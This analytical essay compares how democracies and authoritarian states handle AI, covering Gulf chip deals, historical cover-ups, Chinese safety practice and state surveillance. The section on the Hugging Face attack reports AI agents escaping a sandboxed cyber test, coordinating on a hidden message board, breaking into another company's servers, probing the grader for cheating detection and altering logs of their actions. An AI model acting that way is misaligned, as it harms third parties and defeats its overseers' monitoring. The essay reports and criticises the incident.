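According to Citizen Lab and Amnesty, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have both used Pegasus. Both countries are now buying advanced AI chips. During President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the UAE announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that it will be the largest such site outside the United States. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to both G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, which the Saudi government backs.

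A US rule of July 2026 went further by letting the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, and approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The two Emirati companies must become American companies by April 2027 or apply again. The rule also makes it easier to send UAE agencies goods that the United States restricts for "crime control", a category it uses partly to keep police equipment from abusive governments.

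Qatar followed in November 2026. Under an agreement described in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000, and American companies can install the other 200,000 in data centres they run in Qatar.

The American government justifies the UAE rule by citing the country's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its controls on re-exports. Supporters add that the Gulf states have the money and energy to build data centres, and would turn to China if the United States did not work with them. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the deepening cooperation with the UAE and Qatar as part of an American effort to reduce China's advantage in technology. There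 is some evidence that this bargaining works. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had agreed to sell its Chinese holdings and remove Huawei equipment.

However, that concession was about China, as are most of the safeguards in the later deals. The Commerce Department's conditions for Qatar cover physical access, remote access and customer checks. These may stop smuggling or keep a Chinese company from secretly renting the chips, but none directly limits what Qatar's government does to people in Qatar. The argument about China has also weakened, since the United States approved shipments of 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

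Amodei's list of possible abusers includes non-democratic countries with large data centres, because their governments could seize the facilities. American operators in Qatar reduce this danger in normal times by controlling the software and the accounts. They would have less control if soldiers entered the building, although the chips would be less useful without spare parts, updates and the best models. The risk grows with the share of the world's compute that the Gulf hosts. Chips that a government owns outright are a more immediate concern, because it can use them for surveillance without seizing anything.

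American institutions have done little to restrain the deals. The Commerce Department issued the UAE rule without first inviting public comment, as export law allows, and Hancock notes that Congress has limited direct power because the executive branch grants the licences. Some members want to write stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill. The deals also involve a possible conflict of interest. In 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, used a digital currency from a Trump family business to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The White House denied any conflict. Under the July 2026 rule, officials are to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

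If the United States would supply chips to the Gulf states regardless of how their governments behaved, it could not use the chips to press for reform. This is the same problem Dunning described. An American threat to withhold the chips would have little effect if the rulers could turn to China, or believed that Washington was too afraid of China to refuse them.

### Gulf money for Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the best-known case for keeping AI from autocracies, has accepted money from them. In July 2025, WIRED obtained a message in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff that it would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar and admitted that this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his explanation that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to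 run a business on.

Amodei argued that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. According to *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, a copy of WIRED's report, he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would give the investors no leverage. He was more worried about building large data centres in the region. He conceded that investors could gain some soft power if the company hoped for more of their money later.

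Gulf stakes in Anthropic have since grown. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested again in 2026, in a $65 billion funding round (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public that November, and Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) describes Gulf investors as major players. Fitzgerald's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) singles out MGX.

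Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, contrasts Anthropic's warnings about repressive governments with its part-ownership by Abu Dhabi. The charge of inconsistency is fair, though Amodei's distinction between money and computing power has some merit. A shareholder receives profits but not the models, so owning shares does not provide a tool for monitoring dissidents. But the profits strengthen the rulers who receive them, and those rulers can spend the money on chips. Amodei's defence also relies on the same argument as the case for the chip deals, that refusing would only give the advantage to a less careful competitor. Every competing company and government can make this argument, including those that Anthropic considers less careful.

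## Accidents, secrecy and the willingness to stop

Condoleezza Rice's preference for a democracy's mistakes over a dictatorship's rests on the assumption that open societies find and correct dangerous errors sooner. Famine is the clearest evidence for this. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported false harvest figures, the state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no independent democracy with a fairly free press had ever had a major famine.

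Democracies have hidden many accidents in laboratories, reactors and weapons programmes. Such accidents are easier to hide than a famine, which any reporter can see by visiting an affected village.

### Cover-ups in open and closed states

| Event | What officials hid | Delay | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear waste explosion, 1957 | The explosion | 19 years, and 32 until an official admission | An exiled scientist, then Gorbachev's reforms |
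| Windscale reactor fire, Britain, 1957 | The full inquiry report | 30 years | The routine opening of old government files |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | The cause | 13 years | The collapse of the Soviet Union |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The accident, then the reactor's design faults | Under 3 days, then about 5 years | Swedish radiation monitors, then new inquiries |
| COVID-19 in Wuhan, 2019–20 | Spread between people | About 3 weeks | Growing numbers of cases, some of them abroad |
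| American plutonium injections, 1945–47 | The patients' identities | At least 46 years | A newspaper reporter |
| Hydrogen bombs dropped on North Carolina, 1961 | How close one came to exploding | 52 years | A freedom of information request |
| American hydrogen bomb lost at sea, 1965 | How near it was to Japanese islands | 24 years | Researchers who read navy records |

In April 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Two local pathologists hid tissue samples until it was safe to publish. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Meselson had earlier thought the meat explanation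 plausible, so free inquiry in other countries did not make up for the secrecy of Soviet records.

Five days before the Sverdlovsk leak, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant's owner at first played down the accident, but the news was public within hours, and a presidential commission published its findings seven months later. The commission found that a similar fault had occurred at another American plant in 1977, and that an engineer's warning about it had never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

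A suppressed warning also contributed to the much worse accident at Chernobyl. Tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Nobody properly explained this to the operators at Chernobyl. Soviet officials admitted the accident only after Swedish workers detected the fallout, and for years they mostly blamed the operators. Both countries failed to pass on a warning, but the American public learned the reasons within months, while the Soviet public had to wait years.

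Chinese officials hid less in 2020 than Soviet officials had, and for a shorter time, but the delay may have done far more harm because infections were doubling every few days. Wuhan's health authority announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. Three days later, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about it. Chinese laboratories had largely worked out the virus's genome by the end of December, but nobody published it until the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released it without permission on 11 January. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". The government did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, about three weeks after Wuhan's first announcement.

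Good information did not guarantee a good response. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February 2020 that the virus was deadly and spread through the air, but in public he kept comparing it to flu. Americans heard the recording seven months later.

The American cases in the table look much more like the Soviet ones. Doctors working for the atomic bomb project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent. In a 1947 memo, an official ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret because they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A congressional report described some of the experiments in 1986 but attracted little attention. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, identified several of the patients, and the energy secretary then opened the files. A presidential committee counted about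 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, many of them harmless. President Clinton apologised, and the government compensated some of the families.

Officials were just as slow to tell the truth about nuclear weapons. The Air Force admitted the 1961 crash in North Carolina but assured the public that the bombs could not have exploded. In 2013 the journalist Eric Schlosser published a 1969 report in which a government engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

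A few famous cases cannot establish a rate, and the list omits successful cover-ups, which are probably more common in closed states. Still, the pattern is clear enough to be useful. Democracies expose civilian accidents much faster. They have no obvious advantage in speed where officials can classify the evidence, although people in an open society can eventually force its release without waiting for the government to fall. Most advanced AI in the United States is still a civilian product. If the government moved its development into secret military programmes, the country would lose much of the advantage that Rice describes.

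### Two figures about Chinese laboratories

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper that Chinese AI laboratories are less careful than American ones. It reports that only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also reports that under a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets round a model's refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

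The paper does not identify who made the first count. That count also covers only what companies publish, not what they or the government test. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but most published results are anonymous. Customers and independent researchers therefore cannot find out which company's model failed, though officials can. The low count probably understates how much testing takes place in China but fairly reflects how little the public learns from it.

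The second figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests. The commerce secretary presented the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI", which is a reason for other testers to repeat the work. But the gap is too wide for presentation to explain, and Anthropic cites an independent test from April 2026 that also found a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, much less likely than American ones to refuse dangerous requests about weapons.

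Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model released by then, meaning one that users can download and run themselves. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No publicly available attack hijacked it while it was working as an agent. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's code without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

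CAISI tested the American models with their companies' outer filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service. This makes the comparison harsher on Z.ai as a company, but it is a fair test of the danger, because a criminal can also run the model without those filters and retrain it to remove its refusals altogether. An open model that is capable enough is therefore risky even if it behaves well as released. Chinese companies release more of their best models with open weights, but they do so as a commercial strategy, not because of one-party rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 comparison, also had open weights.

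### Chinese rules and research on AI safety

Chinese law makes companies register public chatbots and test them for forbidden content, so the Chinese government already has more formal control over their release than Washington does. China's rules on catastrophic risks are much weaker. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments that closely resembled those of foreign developers. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier set of international commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. A reader objected that DeepSeek and others had described in July 2025 how they were carrying out the December 2024 commitments.

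Elmgren and colleagues were more impressed by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. In 2025 it published a detailed plan for managing risks from frontier AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as deception and help with biological weapons. The lab used testing software written by the British government's AI institute. China's new national AI safety body had well-known leaders but no dedicated staff or budget, and worked mainly on diplomacy.

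Chinese official documents now mention the gravest risks more often, but they do not always do much about them. A national framework from September 2025 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment found its remedy vague, since it said only that developers should assess such flaws more closely. China revised its cybersecurity law soon afterwards to mention AI safety, but the change created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, published by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. *AI Safety in China #24* covers a November 2025 CAICT report that treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority and found that most of the coding models it had tested lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse.

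Chinese work on AI safety sped up in 2026. CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February, and a national standards committee set up a group for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter's archive also records a September warning from the national AI regulator about loss of control, a third version of the safety framework and a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

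Concordia AI also runs a service that tracks the risks of models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. In early 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. An independent group in China can therefore publicly criticize Chinese models by name, at least on this subject. Publishing evidence that a Chinese company or ministry had concealed an accident would be riskier.

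### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious AI accident known so far happened at an American company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, using computers with no direct access to the internet. The models found previously unknown flaws in a program that supplied software packages to these computers, used the program to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

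Many copies of the models worked on the attack together, using the same package program as a message board because it let them leave notes for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the board and 700 joined the attack. A few refused, including one that noted the others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical".

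OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw them using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package program. Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the board, though the leaders of the repair did not know the board existed. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

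Hugging Face, the victim, told the public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but did not identify the system's owner. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which had by then gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

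Outsiders then pressed OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions, while the company promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August. By then it had hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and had invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate the models' behaviour.

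That investigation improved on OpenAI's first account. In July the company said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic marker worked, in case it could detect that they had cheated, and some altered the records of their own actions. They had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the marker did not check how an agent had found the answer.

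The inquiry was also narrow. Wijk and two colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But OpenAI had asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, so the public depends on the company's own account of why it missed the signs in May. Forlini notes that OpenAI also omitted from its report the instructions it had given the agents.

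Very little of this became public because American law required it. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it far from clear whether the laws of California, New York or Illinois required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did. It also reports that OpenAI later asked California for a stricter law.

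The truth still came out much faster than in the historical cases, ten days after the break-in and in detail within seven weeks. OpenAI deserves some of the credit, but its victim could publish freely and was already tracing the attack, so the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. The earlier escapes in May and June, which had no such victim, stayed private until the investigation. A Chinese company in the same position would have had to consider whether the authorities wanted the news out, and so would a Chinese victim. We can only guess how a Chinese laboratory would act, though, because no comparable accident at one is publicly known.

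The accident also led OpenAI to require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It had such monitors before the attack but did not run them on these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Two days after OpenAI's admission, two House members from opposite parties introduced a bill that would let the government order emergency limits on AI systems, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026). The bill was only a proposal, and the quick corrections came from the company, which could also reverse them.

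### Who has slowed down in the United States?

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. In September, Amodei gave two reasons for the whole industry to slow down, the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check its practices and report incidents.

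Anthropic then delayed a training run of its own. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, accepts that their concern about safety must be real to some extent but points to the competitive, financial and political interests that also affect what they say. Companies can also drop their promises, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026 with a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The delay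 is better evidence than the endorsements because Anthropic gave something up, but it was short and the company chose its length.

President Trump has resisted rules that would make such caution compulsory. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. American checks and balances have protected the modest rules that exist, but they have not led to a national law that would require a company to stop.

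### Was safety China's motive?

People who think China is more willing to slow down often mention two decisions. The first involved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip that Trump allowed the company to sell to China in December 2025. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it and held up shipments. A government that wanted to win a race at any cost would presumably have taken every chip it could get.

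Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chip had a drawback. Lawfare reports that nearly every AI researcher its writers met in China complained of too little computing power. But the government evidently wanted to create a market for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. It also distrusted the hardware, and in 2025 its internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in an earlier chip. If Beijing had refused the H200 because it feared advanced AI, it would have limited Chinese AI chips too, but it has spent heavily to produce more of them.

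The second decision is a series of rulings that protect workers. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company had automated the work of a man who collected map data and then dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when circumstances change so much that the contract can no longer be carried out. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business choice and did not count as such a change. Courts have ruled similarly since, and the government has publicised the results.

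These rulings could slow the spread of AI through the economy by making it less profitable for employers, who may have to retrain workers or keep paying them. They do not limit how capable laboratories may make their models. Their likely purpose is to prevent unemployment and the unrest it might cause, a worry that also appears in the 2025 safety framework, which predicted a sharp fall in demand for traditional labour. Protecting workers is a good reason to slow the use of a technology, but it gives little indication of whether the government would halt a dangerous training run.

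Motives matter because they suggest how long the restraint will last. Once Chinese factories can make enough good chips, refusing American ones will no longer hold Chinese laboratories back. According to Victor Shih, the party fears losing control to an AI. That fear would be a more lasting reason to stop, but neither decision is evidence of it.

Recent choices by Chinese companies are more relevant. Concordia AI records that in the second half of 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and the makers of Kimi limited its help with cyberattacks. Each company gave up some convenience or business, apparently for safety. But these were limits on release and use, and no Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have delayed a major training run for safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Chinese laboratories have also had less reason to delay. A joint American and British evaluation that Lawfare cites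 put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier, so its makers could see how models of similar ability had behaved in use before releasing their own.

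## How democracies and authoritarian states use AI for surveillance and war

Democracies and authoritarian states already use AI to watch people and to choose targets in war. Some of the most direct evidence about how they would use stronger systems comes from how they use today's and what happens when someone objects.

### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six government AI systems from the first idea to their present use. To cover different kinds of regime, it takes one system from each of six countries. Each system had to clearly use machine learning or similar methods, serve surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, and have enough public documentation in English.

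| System | Country | What it does | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read the number plates of passing cars | Police often give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits useless |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Look for suspects among people in the street | Officers have wide discretion and follow a patchwork of guidance |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged Amsterdam welfare applications for fraud checks | It wrongly flagged more foreign applicants, and the city dropped it |
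| Lavender | Israel | Marked suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each one |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines data on people in Xinjiang and flags some to the police | Officials used it to send Uyghurs to camps |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

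Sania and colleagues expected the systems' features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Police in America, Britain, China and Russia all combined data from many sources. British, Chinese and Russian police also used records that other agencies had collected for other purposes. American police and Israeli analysts both had safeguards that they could easily ignore. Repression also did not require advanced AI. The Xinjiang platform uses modern cameras, but simple rules determine whom the police detain.

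These findings are limited evidence that democracies and authoritarian states are equally dangerous, because Sania and colleagues did not compare how many people each system harmed. A welfare trial in Amsterdam therefore counts as much as mass detention in Xinjiang. They looked for features that make repression easier and left the features that restrain it for later work. Their material suggests that these restraints differ between democracies and authoritarian states. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck for bias, published the results and abandoned the system when it did worse than the old method. Outside experts also evaluated the British vans. But Israel disclosed as little about oversight of Lavender as China and Russia did about their systems, so democracies may lose much of this advantage when the armed forces are in charge.

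### Surveillance in Xinjiang

About 25 million people live in Xinjiang, in north-west China, and more than half of them belong to mostly Muslim minorities such as the Uyghurs. A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data on residents from cameras, checkpoints, phones, medical records and electricity meters. Some of the cameras run software designed to pick out Uyghur faces. Officials also add reports, for instance that someone has donated to a mosque.

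In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform. The app directed officers to investigate people for behaviour that was almost all legal: using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours, or having any of 51 network tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp, on their phones.

Leaked Chinese documents, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" camps and arrested another 706. Researchers commonly estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their height. The government said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated, but it had also moved many people into ordinary prisons. Regional prosecutors reported charging more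 than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021.

The Chinese government cites its 2015 counter-terrorism law and a 2017 Xinjiang regulation that lists "abnormal" beards and refusing to watch state television among the signs of extremism. Xinjiang amended the regulation to authorise the camps only in October 2018, more than a year after officials began filling them.

The victims have had almost no remedy. The UN human rights office reported in 2022 that people in the camps had no lawyers or independent review of their detention, and that the abuses might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the report. Relatives who complained inside Xinjiang risked detention themselves, so most of the pressure came from exiles and foreign governments.

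### Number-plate cameras in the United States

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells roadside cameras to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Each camera photographs every passing car, and software records its number plate, make and colour. The police can look up where a particular car has been, using their own cameras and those that other customers have agreed to share. They can also set an alert for when the car next appears.

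According to Sania and colleagues, the company operates in more than 6,000 cities and connects its cameras to national police databases that are often out of date. The cameras almost certainly record more people than the Xinjiang platform does, but they collect much less information about each person.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that an officer in Texas had used the network to search more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had an abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined 12 million searches from late 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

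No US federal law specifically covers cameras that read number plates. Police generally don't need a warrant to read a plate, because drivers display it in public. But in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for records of a phone's location over a long period, and in 2024 two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, relied on that decision to sue over their city's cameras. Several states limit what the police may share, but Sania and colleagues found that federal agencies got round such limits through informal arrangements with local officers.

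Americans have real remedies, but they are patchy. In August 2025 an Illinois audit found that Flock had given federal border agents access to the state's data in breach of state law, and the company paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. That October, California's attorney general sued a city for sharing data with other states. Austin, Texas, and several other cities have ended their Flock contracts. However, drivers usually never learn that police have wrongly searched for them, and it is hard to say who is responsible when the cameras have so many separate owners.

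The two systems differ most in what follows a mistake. Someone wrongly flagged in Xinjiang could spend years in a camp without trial, whereas a wrong alert from an American camera usually leads to a traffic stop, which can be frightening and occasionally dangerous, and the driver can sue afterwards. The American system is far better in this respect, but its limits on surveillance come from courts, state governments and city councils, and the cameras would work just as well for a government that had overcome them.

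### Does AI make repression more effective?

Xinjiang does not show how much AI adds to repression, because rulers filled prison camps long before they had computers. The best evidence on AI's effect is "AI-tocracy", a 2023 paper by Beraja, Kao and two other economists on facial recognition in Chinese cities. They compared 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of world news, with almost three million government purchases.

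The study found that after unrest in an area, the local government bought significantly more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras over the next three months. It was harder to find out whether these purchases worked, because places with many protests also buy many cameras. A simple comparison might therefore suggest that cameras cause protests.

The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. If facial recognition deters protest, weather that normally brings people onto the streets should have less effect where the police already have more of the technology. The data fitted this prediction, even after the economists allowed for differences such as local wealth.

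They also found that companies that won facial recognition contracts produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers. Repression and innovation might therefore support each other, contrary to the old hope that dictatorships would fall behind because they stifle new ideas.

Facial recognition may not explain the fall in protests, because although the weather is random, the purchases are not, and a city that buys more of the technology may also recruit more informers or censor local news more strictly. Stricter censorship would keep protests out of the database even if they still took place. The economists acknowledge that they could not measure the technology's effect directly. Fewer protests also would not show that the technology kept the Communist Party in power longer, since the party was in no obvious danger of falling during those years.

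### False alarms and digital praetorians

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that a system for predicting dissent forces a ruler to choose between two kinds of error. If the police set a low threshold for calling someone risky, they catch more real opponents but also many innocent people, who may turn against the regime. With a higher threshold, they miss some opponents.

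An example with invented numbers shows how hard the choice can be. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million people would organise a serious protest:

- At a low threshold, the system catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police then have 900 organisers on a list of about 101,000 people.
- At a high threshold, it catches 50% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The list falls to about 10,500 people, but 500 organisers are not on it.

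Better software would shorten both lists, but real organisers are so rare that the choice would remain. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that citizens learn to avoid detection and that local officials manipulate the figures. They expect the government to swing between harsh control and sudden relaxation, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-COVID policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022, protesters in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, and the government relaxed the rules within weeks.

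A smaller case from the same period fits their argument better, because it involved a digital system that labeled people as risky. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou changed the health codes of 1,317 bank customers to red, which barred them from moving freely. The customers were not ill, but many wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. After a national outcry, the authorities punished five of the officials.

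False alarms restrain a dictator only if they harm people whose anger he has reason to fear. In Xinjiang, the government accepted an enormous number of false alarms for years, because the people it wrongly detained had little power and most other Chinese citizens heard nothing about the detentions.

Rulers also have to worry about the people who work for them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier. Dictators have usually preferred loyal officials to able ones because an able general is also the best placed to lead a coup. Their governments perform badly as a result. They could use AI to avoid this trade-off, either by watching their officials more closely or by replacing them with machines.

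China has used AI to monitor its own officials. Its Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and caught 8,700 people engaging in embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments disliked it so much that they began withdrawing it in 2019. AI can also replace state employees. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of its federal government's operations within two years. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said with some satisfaction that several of its presenters are AI-generated and so cannot be arrested.

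Gunitsky and Schneier think the plan has a flaw, because the ruler cannot judge whether the people who build and maintain the machines are doing honest work. An engineer could delay an alert or hide a threat during a coup without anyone in the palace noticing. They call such people digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who came to install and depose emperors. Most dictators would also depend on foreign suppliers. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run the new Abu Dhabi data centre, so the US government could cut it off.

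This argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will free dictators from other people altogether, but it offers less comfort to their subjects. A few engineers may be able to betray a ruler in favour of a rival, but they cannot replace, as a check on his power, the thousands of soldiers who might once have refused to fire on a crowd. A regime can also pay a small group very well. After technical workers began to flee Russia in 2022, the government gave such workers cheap mortgages and exempted them from military service. The ruler's dependence would shrink further if AI systems learned to maintain themselves. Gunitsky doubts that this will happen soon, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that it will.

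### Human review in recent wars

Democracies and authoritarian states both say that people remain in charge of their weapons. In practice, human control varies a great deal, and outsiders know most about Israel's case. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. They said that Lavender, an AI system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked some 3,700 people.

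The officers said they often did little more than confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database to help analysts, who had to check for themselves that each target met the requirements of international law. Both accounts include a human check, so the dispute is about whether it could have stopped a mistake. A 20-second check is too short for that. Abraham was at least able to publish the allegations in Israel, despite military censorship of the press.

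The American military began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuela, though it is unclear what Claude did. The military has also acknowledged using AI in the war with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

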